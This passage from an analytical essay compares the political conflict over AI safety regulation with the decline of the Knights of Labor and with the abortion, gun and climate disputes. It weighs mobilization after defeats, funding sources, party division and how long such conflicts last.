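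Employers fought back quickly. Chicago's packinghouse workers suffered a severe defeat in the fall of 1886. In August 1887, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016), leather manufacturers in Newark, New Jersey, locked out their workers to crush the Knights of Labor. By 1890 the Knights had at most 100,000 members.

The sociologist Kim Voss argues that the Knights of Labor's rapid gains provoked a countermovement of employers too strong for the Knights to resist. Vidomus, who summarizes her work, adds that the American government did not intervene as the English and French governments did. Solidarities' *The Collapse of the Knights of Labor* attributes the collapse to violent opposition from the state as well as employers, especially after a bomb exploded at a labor rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square in May 1886. The two accounts are compatible, since a government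 can suppress protests without making employers negotiate.

The Knights also damaged themselves. Verso Books' *Knights of Labor* describes how their leader, Terence Powderly, condemned the men convicted of the bombing, turned against strikes and forced out his critics, after which many members left in 1887 and 1888. Most of them left after the packinghouse defeat, which favors Voss's explanation, but the defeats may have made the quarrels worse.

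AI companies could not easily destroy the safety movement this way. An employer could dismiss a member of the Knights of Labor and hire someone else, but an AI developer can't lock out a nonprofit's staff because it doesn't employ them. A developer can fire its own researchers, as OpenAI did in 2026, though a competitor may hire them. The closest equivalent to a lockout would be the loss of a major funder. The cause could survive even that, as the American labor movement survived when craft unions replaced the Knights.

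### Comparison with AI

| Conflict | When opponents organized | Their funding | Their membership | Political parties | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | After state reforms, and faster after Roe | Churches and many donors | Large | Divided gradually from the 1970s | Over 50 years |
| Guns | 1977, nine years after a major law | Dues and donations | Millions, many with other reasons to join | Divided after decades of weaker partisanship | Over 50 years |
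| Climate | 1989, before binding limits | Companies, foundations and unknown donors | Small | Divided | Over 35 years |
| Knights of Labor | 1886–1887, at the Knights' peak | Employers | Businesses | Labor ran its own candidates in some cities | A few years |
| AI | 2022 online; 2025 for the main super PAC | A few investors and executives | A small online movement and a purchased list | Both split | About four years |

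The prediction that a serious defeat will mobilize the losing side holds up well despite the differences between these cases. Both sides of the abortion conflict mobilized after defeats. Both sides of the AI conflict probably have too, since the attempt to block state laws in 2025 helped bring about Public First, and Leading the Future launched eight weeks after that attempt failed. Neither response required a mass membership or a settled division between the parties.

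The prediction about steady revenue needs more adjustment, because wealthy donors and companies fund both sides of the AI conflict. The Knights could not match their opponents' money, whereas Anthropic can afford to compete with Andreessen Horowitz. Both sides also depend on fortunes tied to AI, so they could lose money together if the value of AI companies collapsed, which is hard to imagine happening to the NRA and Everytown. The side with steadier revenue should still last longer, but that may be the side whose donors have more of their wealth outside the industry.

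It is also too early to infer the outcome of the AI conflict from its present shape. Moderates still ran the NRA four years after the Gun Control Act, and the Supreme Court didn't overturn Roe until 49 years after deciding it. Leading the Future could last as the NRA has or dissolve as the Global Climate Coalition did, and one election is too little evidence to tell which.

Predictions of a long stalemate are weaker still, because a movement can spend 50 years trying to overturn one ruling only if the ruling still matters by then, and AI changes within months. Technology also changed the abortion conflict, but over about two decades. By 2020, pills accounted for more than half of American abortions, which made access to them a central issue in the courts. OpenAI went from seeking relief from state laws to demanding national safety rules in 18 months, and attributed the change to new AI capabilities.

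Events could also settle part of the AI dispute, whereas they can't settle a dispute about the moral status of a fetus. If AI systems caused a catastrophe, few people would still call the risk imaginary. Without a catastrophe, the climate case suggests that evidence alone will not end the conflict. Scientists became much more certain about global warming after 1989, but organized opposition to climate policy continued.

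The parties may divide over AI as they did over abortion and guns, but the earlier cases don't make this inevitable. Congress passed its first major gun laws in the 1930s with little debate, and the parties took decades to reach their present positions. Gun control groups now give almost entirely to Democrats, according to OpenSecrets. Before the parties had fully divided over abortion, Republican strategists saw that the issue could win them votes. Democrats had a similar incentive in 2026, when data centers became unpopular. But a Democrat who campaigns against data centers won't necessarily support audits of frontier models, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley want stricter federal testing than many Democrats do. If the parties divide, a federal safety law will be harder to pass, and state laws will depend more on which party governs.

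The prediction about revenue may be the first that anyone can check. Public attention to gun violence fell sharply in 2014, and three of Laschever's four groups took in less money than the year before. There is no regular congressional election in 2027, so the AI groups will have to raise money without a campaign to advertise.
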